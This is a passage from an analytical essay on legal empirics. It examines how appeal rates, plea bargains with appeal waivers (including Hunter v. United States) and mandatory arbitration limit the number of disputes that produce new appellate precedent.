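| Other contract | 16% | 68% | 40% | 20% |
| Medical malpractice | 14% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| Assault, slander, libel | 14% | 52% | 65% | 8% |
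| Motor vehicle | 5% | 60% | 30% | 17% |

Even a two-to-one advantage changes few results, because so few losers appeal. On these figures, appeals disturbed about 28 of every 1,000 trial victories for plaintiffs and 16 of every 1,000 for defendants. In *Civil Trials on Appeal*, Waters (2007) found that plaintiffs had won 55% of the earlier set of trials before any appeals and 53% afterwards.

Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg had already found a similar gap in the federal courts. In *Plaintiphobia in the Appellate Courts*, they controlled for the type of case, its complexity, the amount at stake and whether a jury decided it. They concluded that appellate judges probably favour defendants because they wrongly believe trial courts favour plaintiffs.

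Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Linda Elliott, a lawyer at the same court, attacked this conclusion in *Beware of Numbers (and Unsupported Claims of Judicial Bias)*. They suggested that defendants more often appeal on a point of law, while plaintiffs, who usually have to prove their case at trial, more often dispute the facts. Appellate judges decide legal questions afresh but defer heavily to the trial court on facts. Suppose unbiased judges reverse in 50% of appeals about law and 10% of appeals about facts. If three quarters of defendants' appeals and one quarter of plaintiffs' appeals are about law, defendants will win 40% of the time and plaintiffs 20%, which is almost exactly the gap in the state courts.

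Edwards and Elliott also pointed out that Clermont and Eisenberg had found no such gap in the D.C. Circuit, Edwards's own court, and that Clermont and Eisenberg's data did not record what the parties had argued. Clermont and Eisenberg answered in *Judge Harry Edwards* (2002) that this argument would undermine much of the current empirical work on law. Bare court records can establish that a gap exists, but they are weak evidence of what judges were thinking. Edwards and Elliott had no data for their own explanation either, but they said anyone could easily test it by reading the briefs and opinions and recording which appeals depended on law and which on facts.

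The state figures allow a rougher test. Clermont and Eisenberg expected the bias to be strongest when an injured person had won before a jury. Heise and Wells found a wider gap after jury trials (44% to 22%) than after trials before a judge alone (33% to 19%). But the gap was also wider in contract cases (45% to 22%) than in tort cases (37% to 19%), most of which were injury claims, and distrust of sympathetic juries can't easily explain that. Eisenberg and Farber's explanation, that plaintiffs take weaker cases to trial, doesn't depend on sympathy for the injured. In 2009 Eisenberg and Heise gave more weight to judges' attitudes than to selection, but by 2015 they found some support for both.

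If Edwards and Elliott are right, a disproportionate share of the legal questions that appellate judges decide come from defendants' appeals. A machine that rarely ruled against defendants would then keep many of those questions from reaching appellate judges, since a defendant who wins has little reason to appeal.

### Success at trial and success on appeal

Plaintiffs in medical malpractice cases won 24% of trials and kept 67% of the victories that defendants appealed. Plaintiffs who sued over assault, slander or libel won 52% of trials but kept 35% of the victories that defendants appealed. Across all twelve types of case, Heise and Wells found no statistically significant relationship between how often plaintiffs won at trial and how often they kept their victories on appeal.

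They see this as consistent with the Priest–Klein model, since a verdict should help the parties settle the more predictable cases. But with only twelve types of case and 607 defendants' appeals, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial relationship in either direction. Heise and Wells also found that plaintiffs' average win rates were 53% at trial and 59% on appeal, but these averages don't show whether plaintiffs do well on appeal in the same types of case as at trial.

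Eisenberg had found a strong relationship at an earlier stage. In federal cases from 1978 to 1985, plaintiffs did better at trial in the types of case where they also did better on pretrial motions. Heise and Wells suggest several reasons for the difference. The same federal magistrate judge may sometimes have ruled on the motion and presided over the trial, whereas an appeal always goes to different judges. Appeals also call for different skills, and many law firms have separate trial and appellate teams. The question may also change. A jury may decide whether a surgeon was careless, while the appellate judges decide only whether an expert should have testified.

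### Settlement after the verdict

A case that reaches a verdict can still settle before an appellate court rules. Waters found that intermediate appellate courts did not decide 43% of the appeals they received, mostly because the appellant withdrew or made a procedural mistake. Some parties file an appeal mainly to keep the option open while they negotiate.

A plaintiff who has won at trial may accept less than the full award to avoid delay and the risk of reversal. Shanley and Peterson (*Posttrial Adjustments to Jury Awards*, 1987) found that defendants paid an average of 71% of the jury award, and that the largest awards generally shrank the most. When a point of law is in doubt, the parties can therefore agree on a discount instead of having an appellate court resolve the point.

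The defendant's finances also affect which appeals go forward. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and an appeal would cost the defendant $50,000. A company that can pay in full would save $1 million by winning, so a 5% chance of reversal justifies the cost. A company with only $200,000 would save at most that much, so it needs a 25% chance. In *Case Selection After the Trial*, Seabury (2009) argued that defendants who can't pay the whole award will go through with an appeal only when their case is particularly strong, while wealthier ones will also pursue weaker appeals. He tested this on a sample of verdicts in California and New York from 2001 to 2004 and found that defendants' resources strongly influenced what happened after the trial.

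However, an appeal can be strong without being novel. A request to overturn an established precedent usually has a poor chance of success, so a defendant short of money is especially likely to drop it.

### Selection in Chinese cases against government agencies

In *The Selection of Litigation against Government Agencies*, Cui and Wang found evidence of selection by settlement in Chinese national court statistics covering most years from 1989 to 2013. They found it even though suing a government agency in China costs little, which ought to weaken such selection. They compared the share of lawsuits that courts decided with the share of those decisions that plaintiffs won. The two figures should be unrelated if the decided cases were a random sample. But in suits against the police, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share decided went with a fall of 7.8 points in the plaintiffs' win rate.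 The pattern was statistically significant for six of the eleven types of agency they tested.

The average effect across all agencies was only 1.3 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when Cui and Wang counted every case with an unclear outcome as decided. Part of the pattern could also be an artefact, because the share of cases decided and the win rate are both calculated from the number of decided cases. If courts undercounted those cases in some years, the share decided would look too low and the win rate too high.

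The evidence was much weaker for "administrative reconsideration", in which a person asks the government to review its own decision, usually as an alternative to suing. Only 16 to 17% of reconsideration cases led to a lawsuit between 2003 and 2009. If people had dropped the hopeless cases and agencies had conceded those they were clearly going to lose, the remaining lawsuits should have been fairly close. Yet in 2006 the courts upheld the agency in 82% of them, about as often as the reviewing officials had. Cui and Wang suggest that most people who ask for reconsideration never intend to go to court. A low rate of further challenge after a cheap first review may therefore be a poor measure of how many disputes were difficult.

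### Publication and discretionary review as signs of novelty

Appellate judges decided 1,195 of the appeals that Heise and Wells counted, or about one for every 14 trials. That limits how many of those trials could have led to a new precedent, but Heise and Wells didn't record whether any did.

The share of opinions that courts publish could instead be used to estimate how often appeals develop the law. In the 1970s, the federal appeals courts adopted rules under which published opinions are precedents and unpublished ones are not. Judges are generally supposed to publish when a case is noteworthy rather than routine. If they did so consistently, the published share would be a reasonable first estimate.

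Siegelman and Donohue, in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, examined how published cases differ from the rest. They studied federal trial courts, whose rulings do not set precedents, and counted an opinion as published if it appeared in the legal database LEXIS. Of 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the Chicago district between 1972 and 1986, only 20% produced a published opinion. Siegelman and Donohue then compared random samples of about 100 published and 100 unpublished cases:

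| | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Average thickness of the file | 5.2 inches | 2.0 inches |
| Certified as a class action | 13% | 2% |
| Brought under the age discrimination law | 25% | 6% |
| Settled | 35% | 68% |
| Appealed | 20% | 2% |

Age discrimination law was relatively new and still changing, so its large share of the published cases suggests some connection between publication and unsettled law. But the published cases also involved more money and more work, and a judge may write at length about complicated facts without deciding anything new.

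Publication also depends on local habits. In the seven federal districts that Siegelman and Donohue compared, the publication rate for discrimination cases ranged from 5.5% in Atlanta and New Orleans to 30% in Manhattan. Cases in Manhattan are unlikely to have been five times as likely to raise a new question. In Chicago, the rate rose from 6% for cases filed in 1974 to 27% for those filed in 1986. Siegelman and Donohue thought the law had become more complicated, but they couldn't rule out a change in what judges chose to submit for publication.

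Two earlier findings give further reason to doubt that publication is a sign of novelty. Olson interviewed lawyers after their cases ended and found that the cases they thought raised broader legal issues were no more likely to have produced a published opinion. Songer found that appellate judges reversed published trial rulings only slightly more often than unpublished ones, although rulings on new legal questions should be reversed more often. Publication by appellate courts is probably a better sign of new law, because the decision to publish also determines whether the opinion is binding, but that decision still depends on what each judge considers worth publishing.

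Discretionary review is a stricter filter. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) reports that federal trial courts decide 6.9 times as many cases as the federal appeals courts and about 3,000 times as many as the Supreme Court, so the appeals courts decide about 435 cases for each one the Supreme Court decides. In state courts, the parties to trials that ended in 2005 filed 1,290 first appeals and only 226 further ones.

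A supreme court that chooses its cases can look for unsettled questions, but it may also take a case to correct a serious mistake or to enforce a precedent that lower courts have ignored. It may leave a new question alone until several lower courts have considered it. If an intermediate court has already settled a point sensibly, as it might with the forgotten $20 transfer, the supreme court may never need to hear it, and a count of only discretionary cases would miss the intermediate court's precedent.

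The effect of judges' political views on their votes is another possible clue. Epstein and colleagues cite a survey of earlier research in which this effect was about twice as strong in the Supreme Court as in the appeals courts, and they report an even weaker effect in the trial courts. This fits the idea that open questions are more common in higher courts, since judges have more room to follow their own views when legal authority doesn't settle the answer. But Supreme Court justices also have no higher court to reverse them, so they might vote more freely even on the same mix of cases.

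### What a direct measure would need

A few researchers have classified what appeals are about. The sequel to Waters's report, *Civil Trials on Appeal Part 2*, sorts the issues in appellate opinions by the type of error the parties alleged. One type is a mistake in applying contract law, which could include both cases where the judge overlooked a well-known rule and cases where there was no rule to follow. The classification therefore doesn't show how many appeals raised new legal questions. Recording whether each appeal concerned law or facts, as Edwards and Elliott proposed, would help, but it wouldn't identify the new questions, because most legal questions already have an answer.

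To measure novelty directly, researchers would have to start with a random sample of first-instance rulings, appealed or not. For each ruling, lawyers would list the legal questions that affected the result and check whether binding authority had already answered them when the ruling was made. The lawyers would need to do this without knowing whether anyone had appealed, because a question can look more important once an appellate court has written about it. The researchers could then find out whether the parties settled, whether an appellate court answered or avoided each question, and whether any answer became a precedent.

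Novel cases that end in default judgments would be particularly difficult to identify. If the woman with the store card never replied to the complaint, the transfer might not appear in the file, and a researcher would have to get her bank records to discover that her case was novel. Cases in which a settled rule ought to change would be even harder to identify, since lawyers will disagree about what counts as a good reason to change it. Researchers could at least record whether a party asked for a change and whether a court or legislature later made one.

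Novel disputes are probably rare, so even careful readers could badly overcount them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rulings depend on a new legal question. If the readers spot 18 of these but wrongly mark 5% of the other 980 as novel, they will report 67 novel disputes, of which 49 are routine. To remove the routine ones, a specialist in the relevant area of law would have to check each ruling the readers marked.

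A count would also treat every new question as equal, but the facts of the first case to raise a question can influence the rule the judges make. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court held that apparently neutral job requirements could be discriminatory if they disqualified a disproportionate number of black applicants. The company admitted that it had discriminated before the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, and it had introduced the disputed practices on the day the law came into force. Siegelman and Donohue point out that if Willie Griggs had settled, the Court might never have seen a case with such facts. They suggest that if the same question had arrived later with a more sympathetic employer, the resulting rule might have been far less important.

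## Guilty pleas and appeal waivers in criminal cases

Most American criminal cases end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a concession such as the dismissal of other charges. A plea bargain resembles a civil settlement, but it produces a conviction and a sentence, which the defendant could in principle appeal. However, a defendant who pleads guilty gives up most grounds for an appeal, and many also sign an appeal waiver, a promise not to appeal on the grounds that remain. Criminal cases therefore show how people can give up appeals when accepting a result is much safer than contesting it.

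Plea deals resolve more than 90% of state and federal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Expands Exceptions to Plea-Deal Appeal Waivers*. In a separate opinion in *Hunter v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about appeal waivers, Justice Neil Gorsuch estimated that perhaps 95% of convictions come from plea bargains.

### What a defendant can appeal after pleading guilty

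Suppose the police download the record of a driver's past trips from her car's navigation system without a warrant, and the data place her at the scene of a burglary. No court in her state has decided whether the police need a warrant for this. She asks the trial judge to suppress the data (keep them out of the trial), and the judge refuses. She can appeal that refusal if a jury convicts her, but usually not if she pleads guilty, because then there is no trial at which the data could have affected the verdict.

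Under the federal rules, a defendant can enter a conditional plea, pleading guilty but reserving the right to appeal the judge's ruling on a particular pretrial motion. If the appeal succeeds, the defendant can withdraw the plea. The prosecutor and the judge must both agree to this. A prosecutor who expects to lose the appeal can refuse, or can offer the defendant a better deal for an unconditional plea.

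State rules vary. In Texas, for example, a defendant convicted of a misdemeanor through a plea bargain can appeal an issue that she raised in a written motion before trial, but needs the trial judge's permission to appeal anything else, as King and Heise note in *Misdemeanor Appeals*.

Defendants can still appeal on some grounds after an ordinary guilty plea. In Class v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pleads guilty can argue on appeal that the law he admitted breaking is unconstitutional. The trial judge had mistakenly told Class that he was giving up his right to appeal, and Class had accepted this, but the justices held that it wasn't a waiver. Defendants can also argue that they didn't plead knowingly and voluntarily. In federal court, they can generally appeal the sentence too, unless they have agreed not to.

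### The bargain in Hunter v. United States

Appeal waivers matter most for appeals of sentences. A federal defendant normally signs the waiver before the judge chooses the sentence, so he gives up the right to challenge a sentence he doesn't yet know. Gorsuch cites research that describes such waivers as "rare or nonexistent" forty years ago. Bloomberg Law reports that they are now standard in most plea agreements.

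Munson Hunter faced ten fraud charges that carried up to 300 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a single transaction worth about $38,600, and waived his right to appeal. In return, the government dropped the other nine, which cut the maximum to 30 years. The judge nevertheless took 26 transactions worth about $488,000 into account. That raised the recommended sentence from 15–21 months to 41–51 months, and the judge sentenced Hunter to 51 months.

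The judge also ordered Hunter to take any mental-health medication his doctor prescribed during three years of supervised release, a period of monitoring after prison. Hunter had objected to this condition, and he appealed, arguing that it violated his constitutional right to refuse unwanted medication. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal because of the waiver, without deciding whether the condition was lawful.

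Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter when the case reached the Supreme Court, stressed how much Hunter had gained from the deal. Hunter's 51-month sentence was less than 2% of the 300 years he had risked. This comparison probably overstates the benefit. The recommended sentence already reflected the other transactions, so a conviction on all ten charges might have added far less prison time than the maximum penalties suggest.

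The agreement also listed no separate concession for the waiver, so an outsider can't tell how much the defendant received for the guilty plea and how much for the promise not to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the majority opinion, thought that prosecutors might offer less if defendants could easily escape their waivers. Gorsuch pointed out that the waiver is often part of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives a defendant little chance to bargain over it.

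### When judges refuse to enforce a waiver

Before Hunter, federal appeals courts agreed that a waiver did not bind a defendant who had signed it because of incompetent legal advice. In Garza v. Idaho (2019), a lawyer had ignored his client's requests to appeal because the client had signed appeal waivers. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume that such a failure harmed the client, who could then get another chance to appeal. One reason was that the government might choose not to enforce the waiver. But the Court didn't say which exceptions to waivers judges had to recognise.

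Eight of the twelve regional federal appeals courts had adopted a "miscarriage of justice" exception or a similar one. The Fifth Circuit allowed appeals only if the defendant had received ineffective legal help or the sentence exceeded the legal maximum. The government had once called this approach "draconian", according to FindLaw, but in Hunter it argued for an even stricter rule.

On 18 June 2026, the Supreme Court adopted the miscarriage-of-justice exception by eight votes to one. Kagan reasoned that judges share responsibility for the results of plea agreements because they approve the agreements and decide whether to enforce waivers. Her examples of sentences a defendant could still appeal included one above the legal maximum, one based partly on race, and one that forbade the defendant to become pregnant. Ordinary sentencing mistakes would not be enough. The Court left the Fifth Circuit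 to decide whether Hunter's medication condition met the new test.

Thomas objected that the majority had no legal source for its exception. Congress created the right to appeal a sentence, he argued, and federal defendants had gone without it for more than a century. In his view, Hunter knew that the sentence was uncertain and accepted the risk. Gorsuch doubted that a defendant can knowingly accept an unlawful sentence that no judge has yet imposed.

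The new exception is much better suited to correcting errors than to developing the law. Kagan limited it to obvious errors that no judge could reasonably make. If no appellate court has ruled on a type of release condition, a judge who imposes it will usually have made a reasonable mistake at worst, so the waiver will stand. Even Gorsuch, who read the exception more broadly, was most confident about constitutional rights that were "firmly established" when the judge imposed the sentence. Three other justices thought his reading might be too generous. Appellate courts could still hear some new questions, such as whether any statute authorises the sentence at all, but the error would have to be obvious.

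Experience in the Fourth Circuit, which already recognised the exception, suggests that waivers can themselves become a subject of litigation. Klepper (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Gives More Room for Advocacy in Appeal-Waiver Cases* that no issue comes up more often than waivers for the court-appointed lawyers who handle criminal appeals there. Waivers also lead to more briefs in which the lawyer concedes that there is no arguable ground for appeal than any other issue. These cases appear in the filing statistics, but if the judges enforce the waiver, they do not decide the sentencing question.

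A waiver can also delay appellate review of an issue without preventing it permanently. Thomas noted that Hunter had not shown that any doctor had prescribed him medication he objected to, and that he could ask the trial judge to change the condition at any time. If Hunter refused medication and the judge sent him back to prison, he might be able to appeal that decision. Two federal appeals courts have held that a standard waiver doesn't cover such an appeal, but the Fifth Circuit has left the question open.

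### Felony and misdemeanor appeals in state courts

State courts handle most American prosecutions. *State Criminal Appeals Revealed* (Heise, King and Heise 2017) studied 3,505 appeals by defendants in cases involving felonies, the more serious class of crimes, from a national sample of 2010 decisions. It excluded death-penalty cases and guilty-plea appeals in Michigan, where defendants who plead guilty need permission to appeal.

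Defendants won at least part of what they wanted in 14.9% of the 2,080 first appeals that courts had to hear. They won only 2.8% of the time when they asked a high court to take a case it could refuse, but 44.9% of the time once the court had agreed to hear them. California accounts for much of the low success rate of these requests, with 571 of the 1,425 requests and a success rate of only 0.4%. In the other states combined, a little over 4% succeeded.

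These success rates cover only defendants who appealed. King and Heise estimated that there is about one appeal for every 17 to 45 felony convictions, but no more than one for every 1,250 misdemeanor convictions. The misdemeanor figure comes from roughly 5,300 appeals decided in 2010 and an estimated 6.65 million convictions.

Few states report how many misdemeanor cases end in conviction, so King and Heise assumed a cautious 40%. If the true share were 60%, there would be fewer than 6 appeals per 10,000 convictions. The 5,300 appeals also include many that judges turned away without considering the merits. Figures in the Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Criminal Appeals in State Courts* (Waters, Gallegos and colleagues, 2015) imply about 3,800 decisions on the merits, which is also fewer than 6 per 10,000 convictions. Appellate judges changed the result in about one misdemeanor case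 in 10,000.

Guilty pleas are part of the explanation. Only 1 to 2% of misdemeanor convictions follow a trial, but trials produced at least 40% of the successful misdemeanor appeals in the national sample. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plea, because defendants who insist on a trial may also be more determined to appeal or have better arguments.

King and Heise describe several other obstacles. Some states give misdemeanor defendants no right to appeal, or make them go through a higher trial court first. Defendants who have already served their jail time, or who only owe a fine, may see little point in appealing. Many have no lawyer, and some don't know they can appeal. In one study of Florida's lower courts, judges mentioned the right to appeal to only 24% of the defendants they sentenced at their first hearing.

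Very few misdemeanor appeals clearly raise a question about what a statute means. King and Heise found 20 in a sample of 403, plus 10 that challenged a statute's constitutionality. They couldn't identify the arguments in another 148, so the true numbers may be higher. Driving offences other than drunk driving are the largest category in many trial courts but made up less than 8% of the appeals, so some other crimes were over-represented. Every broad category of crime appeared in the sample, but an appeal about one driving offence may leave questions about the others unanswered.

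In 2018, a New York judge examining a procedural statute for the first time noted that there was little appellate authority on its meaning, because it applied only to misdemeanors and lesser offences in local criminal courts. Eve Primus, a law professor and former public defender, recalled misdemeanor judges who refused to address her legal arguments and told her to save them for appeal. If the client then had no practical way to appeal, no judge ever considered those arguments.

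### Whether the law suffers

In a 2005 article, King and Michael O'Neill discussed the risk that appeal waivers produce "law distortion." King and Heise cite that article when they ask whether some kinds of misdemeanor cases reach appellate courts too rarely for judges to develop the relevant law.

One reason for doubt is that defendants still bring many criminal appeals. State appellate courts resolved an estimated 69,348 in 2010, according to Waters and colleagues. Among the appeals decided on the merits, the most common issue was whether the prosecution had enough evidence, at 15%. Sentencing errors such as excessive terms accounted for 10%, and attempts to suppress evidence for 8%. These courts therefore regularly hear arguments of the kind that pleas and waivers tend to remove.

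As with Barzel's contract disputes, one appeal can be enough to settle a question for later cases. If 999 of 1,000 drivers who object to a search of their navigation data plead guilty, the last one can still get a ruling that protects later drivers. Such a ruling is most likely for common felonies, where many defendants raise the same question and some face years in prison. It is less likely for a minor offence if hardly anyone appeals. Many of the 69,348 appeals depended on the evidence in the particular case, so the total is a poor guide to how many raised a new question.

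Prosecutors can bring some questions to appellate courts themselves. They can't appeal a jury's acquittal, but Congress and many states let them appeal when a judge dismisses a charge, imposes a sentence they consider too lenient, or orders a new trial. Federal prosecutors can also appeal an order suppressing important evidence before the trial begins. The figures from Waters and colleagues show that state prosecutors appeal rarely but do well when they do:

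| Court and appellant | Appeals resolved | Reviewed on the merits | Appellant won at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate court, defendant | 48,999 | 80% | 13% |
| Intermediate court, prosecutor | 1,269 | 75% | 38% |
| Highest court, defendant | 17,737 | 18% | 5% |
| Highest court, prosecutor | 760 | 49% | 40% |

Prosecutors brought only about 3% of these appeals. But *Appeals by the Prosecution*, a study by King and Heise that excluded death-penalty cases, found that prosecutors brought 41% of the criminal appeals that state high courts chose to hear and reviewed on the merits. High courts use this discretion mainly to clarify and change the law, so prosecutors have far more influence over its development than their share of all appeals suggests.

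Prosecutors' appeals can't fully replace the ones that defendants give up, because prosecutors have no reason to challenge rulings in the government's favour. If a federal judge suppresses a driver's navigation data, the prosecutor can appeal, but if the judge admits the data and the driver then pleads guilty, neither side will. Appellate judges may therefore hear mostly about searches that trial judges found unlawful, and prosecutors can choose to appeal the ones with the facts most favourable to the government.

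Scholars disagree about which side this system favours. King and Heise cite Kate Stith, who argued that the limits on prosecutors' appeals push the law towards defendants. If a judge's error favours a defendant who is then acquitted, no appellate court can correct it. Andrew Hessick argued that the government has the advantage because it can coordinate its appeals across many cases, while Vikramaditya Khanna thought the unequal appeal rights had an insignificant effect. Prosecutors' success rates suggest that they choose their appeals carefully. Federal prosecutors also withdrew more than half of the appeals they filed between 2011 and 2016. Neither fact shows whether the law would be better or worse if defendants appealed more often.

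The concessions that defendants receive are better evidence that waivers are a fair exchange than that waivers are good for the law. The driver may be much better off taking an ordinary plea with a year off her sentence than going to trial and appealing. Other drivers gain nothing from her shorter sentence, and they still don't know whether the police need a warrant. The prosecutor, as a repeat player, can consider those future cases when deciding how much to offer her, much as the landlord could pay one tenant to drop an appeal that threatened 1,000 leases.

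Some questions can also reach judges through civil lawsuits. In 2018, a federal judge in Tennessee temporarily blocked the state from suspending the driving licences of people who hadn't paid traffic fines. King and Heise consider such lawsuits a more promising way to regulate misdemeanor courts than expanding the right to appeal, partly because one case can change a policy that affects thousands of people. But someone has to find a plaintiff and pay for the case, which is much less likely if the dispute is only about the wording of an obscure procedural statute.

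## Mandatory arbitration and the supply of precedent

Under mandatory arbitration, a company makes a job or purchase conditional on a contract that sends future disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling is called an award. Many American workers and consumers have accepted such contracts, giving up both a trial judge and an appellate court, whereas a defendant who signs an appeal waiver gives up only the appellate court. Awards set no binding precedent, and judges can rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes. Mandatory arbitration therefore gives some idea of what happens to the law when first rulings move beyond the reach of appellate courts.

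### From a contract clause to a final award

Suppose the store-card agreement contains an arbitration clause, and the woman sues the finance company for demanding a debt she believes is too old to enforce. The company asks the judge to send the dispute to arbitration. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the judge must do so if the clause is valid and covers the claim. An arbitrator reads the documents, perhaps holds a short private hearing, and decides that the forgotten $20 transfer restarted the six-year limit. The company can then ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into an enforceable judgment.

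An arbitrator's authority comes from one contract, so the award binds only the parties to that contract. There is also no higher arbitrator whose rulings the others must follow, so the next borrower could get a different arbitrator and the opposite answer. Estlund (2018) points out in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* that arbitrators usually give only brief reasons and rarely publish them, so the next borrower would probably never hear of the first award.

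For its first sixty years, the Federal Arbitration Act mainly applied to people who had actually agreed to arbitrate. Resnik's *Diffusing Disputes* (2015) dates the change to the mid-1980s, after which the Supreme Court began to enforce clauses that companies imposed on customers and job applicants. In 1991 the Court sent a worker's age discrimination claim to arbitration. In 2011 and 2018 it upheld clauses that stop consumers and workers from bringing claims as a group.

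### What a judge can review

The Act lets a judge set aside an award for corruption or fraud, evident bias, or serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave them. A judge can also correct obvious slips, such as a miscalculation. The Act does not list a mistake about the law as a ground for setting aside an award.

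In Hall Street v. Mattel (2008), a landlord wanted Mattel to pay for cleaning up polluted well water at a factory site it had rented in Oregon. Their arbitration agreement told the trial court to overturn the award if the arbitrator made a legal error. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, partly because he thought Oregon's drinking-water law was not an environmental law within the meaning of the lease. The trial judge disagreed and threw out the award. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that parties cannot add by contract to the Federal Arbitration Act's list of grounds for overturning an award.

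Federal appeals courts had disagreed on this point for years. LeRoy and Feuille had urged the Supreme Court to settle it in a way that protected arbitration from judicial interference. The ruling protects arbitration, but a court reviewing an award under the Act normally can't answer the legal question the arbitrator decided.

States can allow wider review under their own arbitration laws, and the highest courts of California and Texas have done so where the contract clearly provides for it. Such a clause could bring an open legal question before a judge, but a company that writes the contract has little reason to include one. Some federal courts will also set aside an award if the arbitrator knew the law and deliberately ignored it. This ground doesn't apply to a novel dispute, because there is no settled rule to ignore.

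In Shavell's model, narrow review removes most of the expected gain from challenging a mistaken ruling. If judges set aside only 2% of legally mistaken awards, instead of the 60% in the earlier example, a loser with $100,000 at stake could expect to gain $2,000, less than the $3,000 cost of the challenge.

A contract can also provide for a private appeal to other arbitrators. Sidley's *AAA Revises Consumer and Employment Workplace Arbitration Rules* (2025) reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the country's largest arbitration provider, now administers such appeals in consumer cases if the contract allows them and meets the AAA's fairness standards. A private appeal can correct an error for the two parties, but it creates no more precedent than the original award.

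### The argument that doctrine freezes

In 2016 the law professor Myriam Gilles asked what would happen if every case in some field went to arbitration. Allan Erbsen summarized her argument in a review for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Arbitrators would keep applying the rules as judges had last stated them, but no one would publicly refine those rules in response to the facts of new disputes, so the law would stay as it was when the last case left the courts.

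Gilles tested the idea by looking back at antitrust, consumer protection and employment discrimination, three fields in which short statutes leave much of the detail to judges. She found many recent cases in which the parties had a contract with each other and the court's opinion changed or refined the law. If those contracts had contained enforceable arbitration clauses, the courts might never have written those opinions.

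This is good evidence that important precedents often come from disputes that an arbitration clause could cover. It is weaker evidence that the law would not have developed without those disputes, because someone without a clause might have raised the same question a year later. Erbsen therefore expects the law in most fields to change more slowly, not to stop changing. He distinguishes claims that arise only between parties to a contract, such as a customer's claim that a shop misled her about a warranty, from claims that also arise between strangers, such as a photographer's claim that a company copied her pictures. Arbitration could remove the first kind from the courts almost entirely.

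Erbsen also points out that nobody knows how many cases a field needs for its rules to keep developing. If 500 people a year have the same new question, an arbitration clause that keeps 490 of them out of court could still leave enough cases for an appellate ruling. If only two people a year have it, losing the same proportion would probably leave none.

### Claims that nobody brings

Arbitration clauses now cover much of the American workforce. They applied to just over 2% of workers in 1992 and almost a quarter by the early 2000s, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger protection for workers. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin later surveyed employers for the institute and estimated that the clauses covered 56% of non-union private-sector workers, or about 60 million people. Imre Szalai, a law professor, estimated that American consumers had more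 than 800 million arbitration agreements in force in 2018, well over two per person.

Very few mandatory arbitration agreements lead to an arbitration. Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton's *Arbitration Nation*, one of the larger studies of the subject, examined 40,775 cases from four providers. In 2016, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) received 2,879 individual employment claims under employer-written procedures. Surveys suggest that about half of employers' arbitration clauses name the AAA, so the national total may have been roughly twice that.

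Estlund estimated how many claims there would have been if workers covered by an arbitration clause had filed as often as other workers go to court. She started with about 31,000 federal employment lawsuits in 2016 and removed 15% to allow for government employees, who are generally not subject to these clauses, leaving 26,300. She then added an estimated 195,000 state court lawsuits and 350,000 workers in group lawsuits over pay, for a total of 571,300 claims.

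If the 44% of workers without an arbitration clause brought all the lawsuits, the other 56% would be expected to bring about 727,000 claims. If covered workers brought a proportionate share of the lawsuits despite the clause, the expected number falls to 320,000. After subtracting the arbitrations that workers filed, Estlund estimated that between 315,000 and 722,000 claims were "missing."

The result depends heavily on what goes into the court total. The middle row below isn't in Estlund's article but follows from her figures:

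| Claims counted in court | Court total | Expected in arbitration | Share actually filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lawsuits only | 26,300 | 14,700 to 33,500 | 17% to 39% |
| Federal and state lawsuits | 221,300 | 124,000 to 282,000 | 2% to 5% |
| The same, plus workers in group lawsuits | 571,300 | 320,000 to 727,000 | 0.8% to 1.8% |

The last column assumes 5,758 arbitrations, twice the AAA's count for 2016. Estlund used 5,126, twice the AAA's yearly average for 2012 to 2016, but the difference hardly matters. Her total depends much more on her assumption that 7,000 group lawsuits covered an average of 50 workers each, because those workers make up more than half of it.

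The state figure is also doubtful. It comes from Mark Gough, who applied the employment share of state trial verdicts in 2005 (3.3%) to all civil cases filed in 2013. Debt claims are very common in state courts but seldom reach a verdict, so employment cases probably make up a smaller share of filings than of verdicts. On the other hand, Gough's figure leaves out California and several other places. If the true share were only 1%, workers would have filed between 5% and 12% of the expected arbitrations, a smaller shortfall than Estlund's but still a very large one.

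Some of the missing claims may never have arisen. Large employers use arbitration clauses more often, and Estlund acknowledges that they may break the law less. Some also run internal complaint systems that resolve disputes before anyone files a claim. She doubts that these differences explain more than a fraction of the gap.

Lawyers' incentives are a more convincing explanation. Employment lawyers accept only about one in ten potential clients, even for cases that can go to court. Colvin and Gough found that workers won something in 19% of AAA cases that ended between 2003 and 2013. In a separate article, Colvin put the median award for workers who won at $36,500. Estlund compares these figures with a win rate of about 30% and a median award of about $176,000 in federal discrimination cases. The cases may differ in strength, and many settle on unknown terms, so the comparison doesn't show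 that arbitrators are harsher than judges. But it would give a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings good reason to turn away a client who has to arbitrate.

Arbitration's lower price evidently didn't attract many low-paid workers, though some scholars had expected it would. Samuel Estreicher argued that arbitration would give these workers a cheap hearing in place of a lawsuit they could not afford. Cheap machine rulings may likewise fail to attract every unresolved dispute, although the comparison is imperfect because employers write the arbitration clauses and often use them to prevent group claims.

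Most of the missing claims would also not have produced precedent, because they would have settled or raised nothing new. If arbitration clauses kept 100,000 claims a year from being filed anywhere, and one in 2,000 would have led to an appellate ruling on an open question, the law would lose 50 such rulings a year. Estlund's data can't show whether the actual proportion is one in 2,000 or one in 50,000.

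### Whether courts have run short of cases

The 31,000 federal employment lawsuits in 2016 show that arbitration had not eliminated such litigation. But counts of lawsuits, published opinions or appeals don't show how many raised a new legal question.

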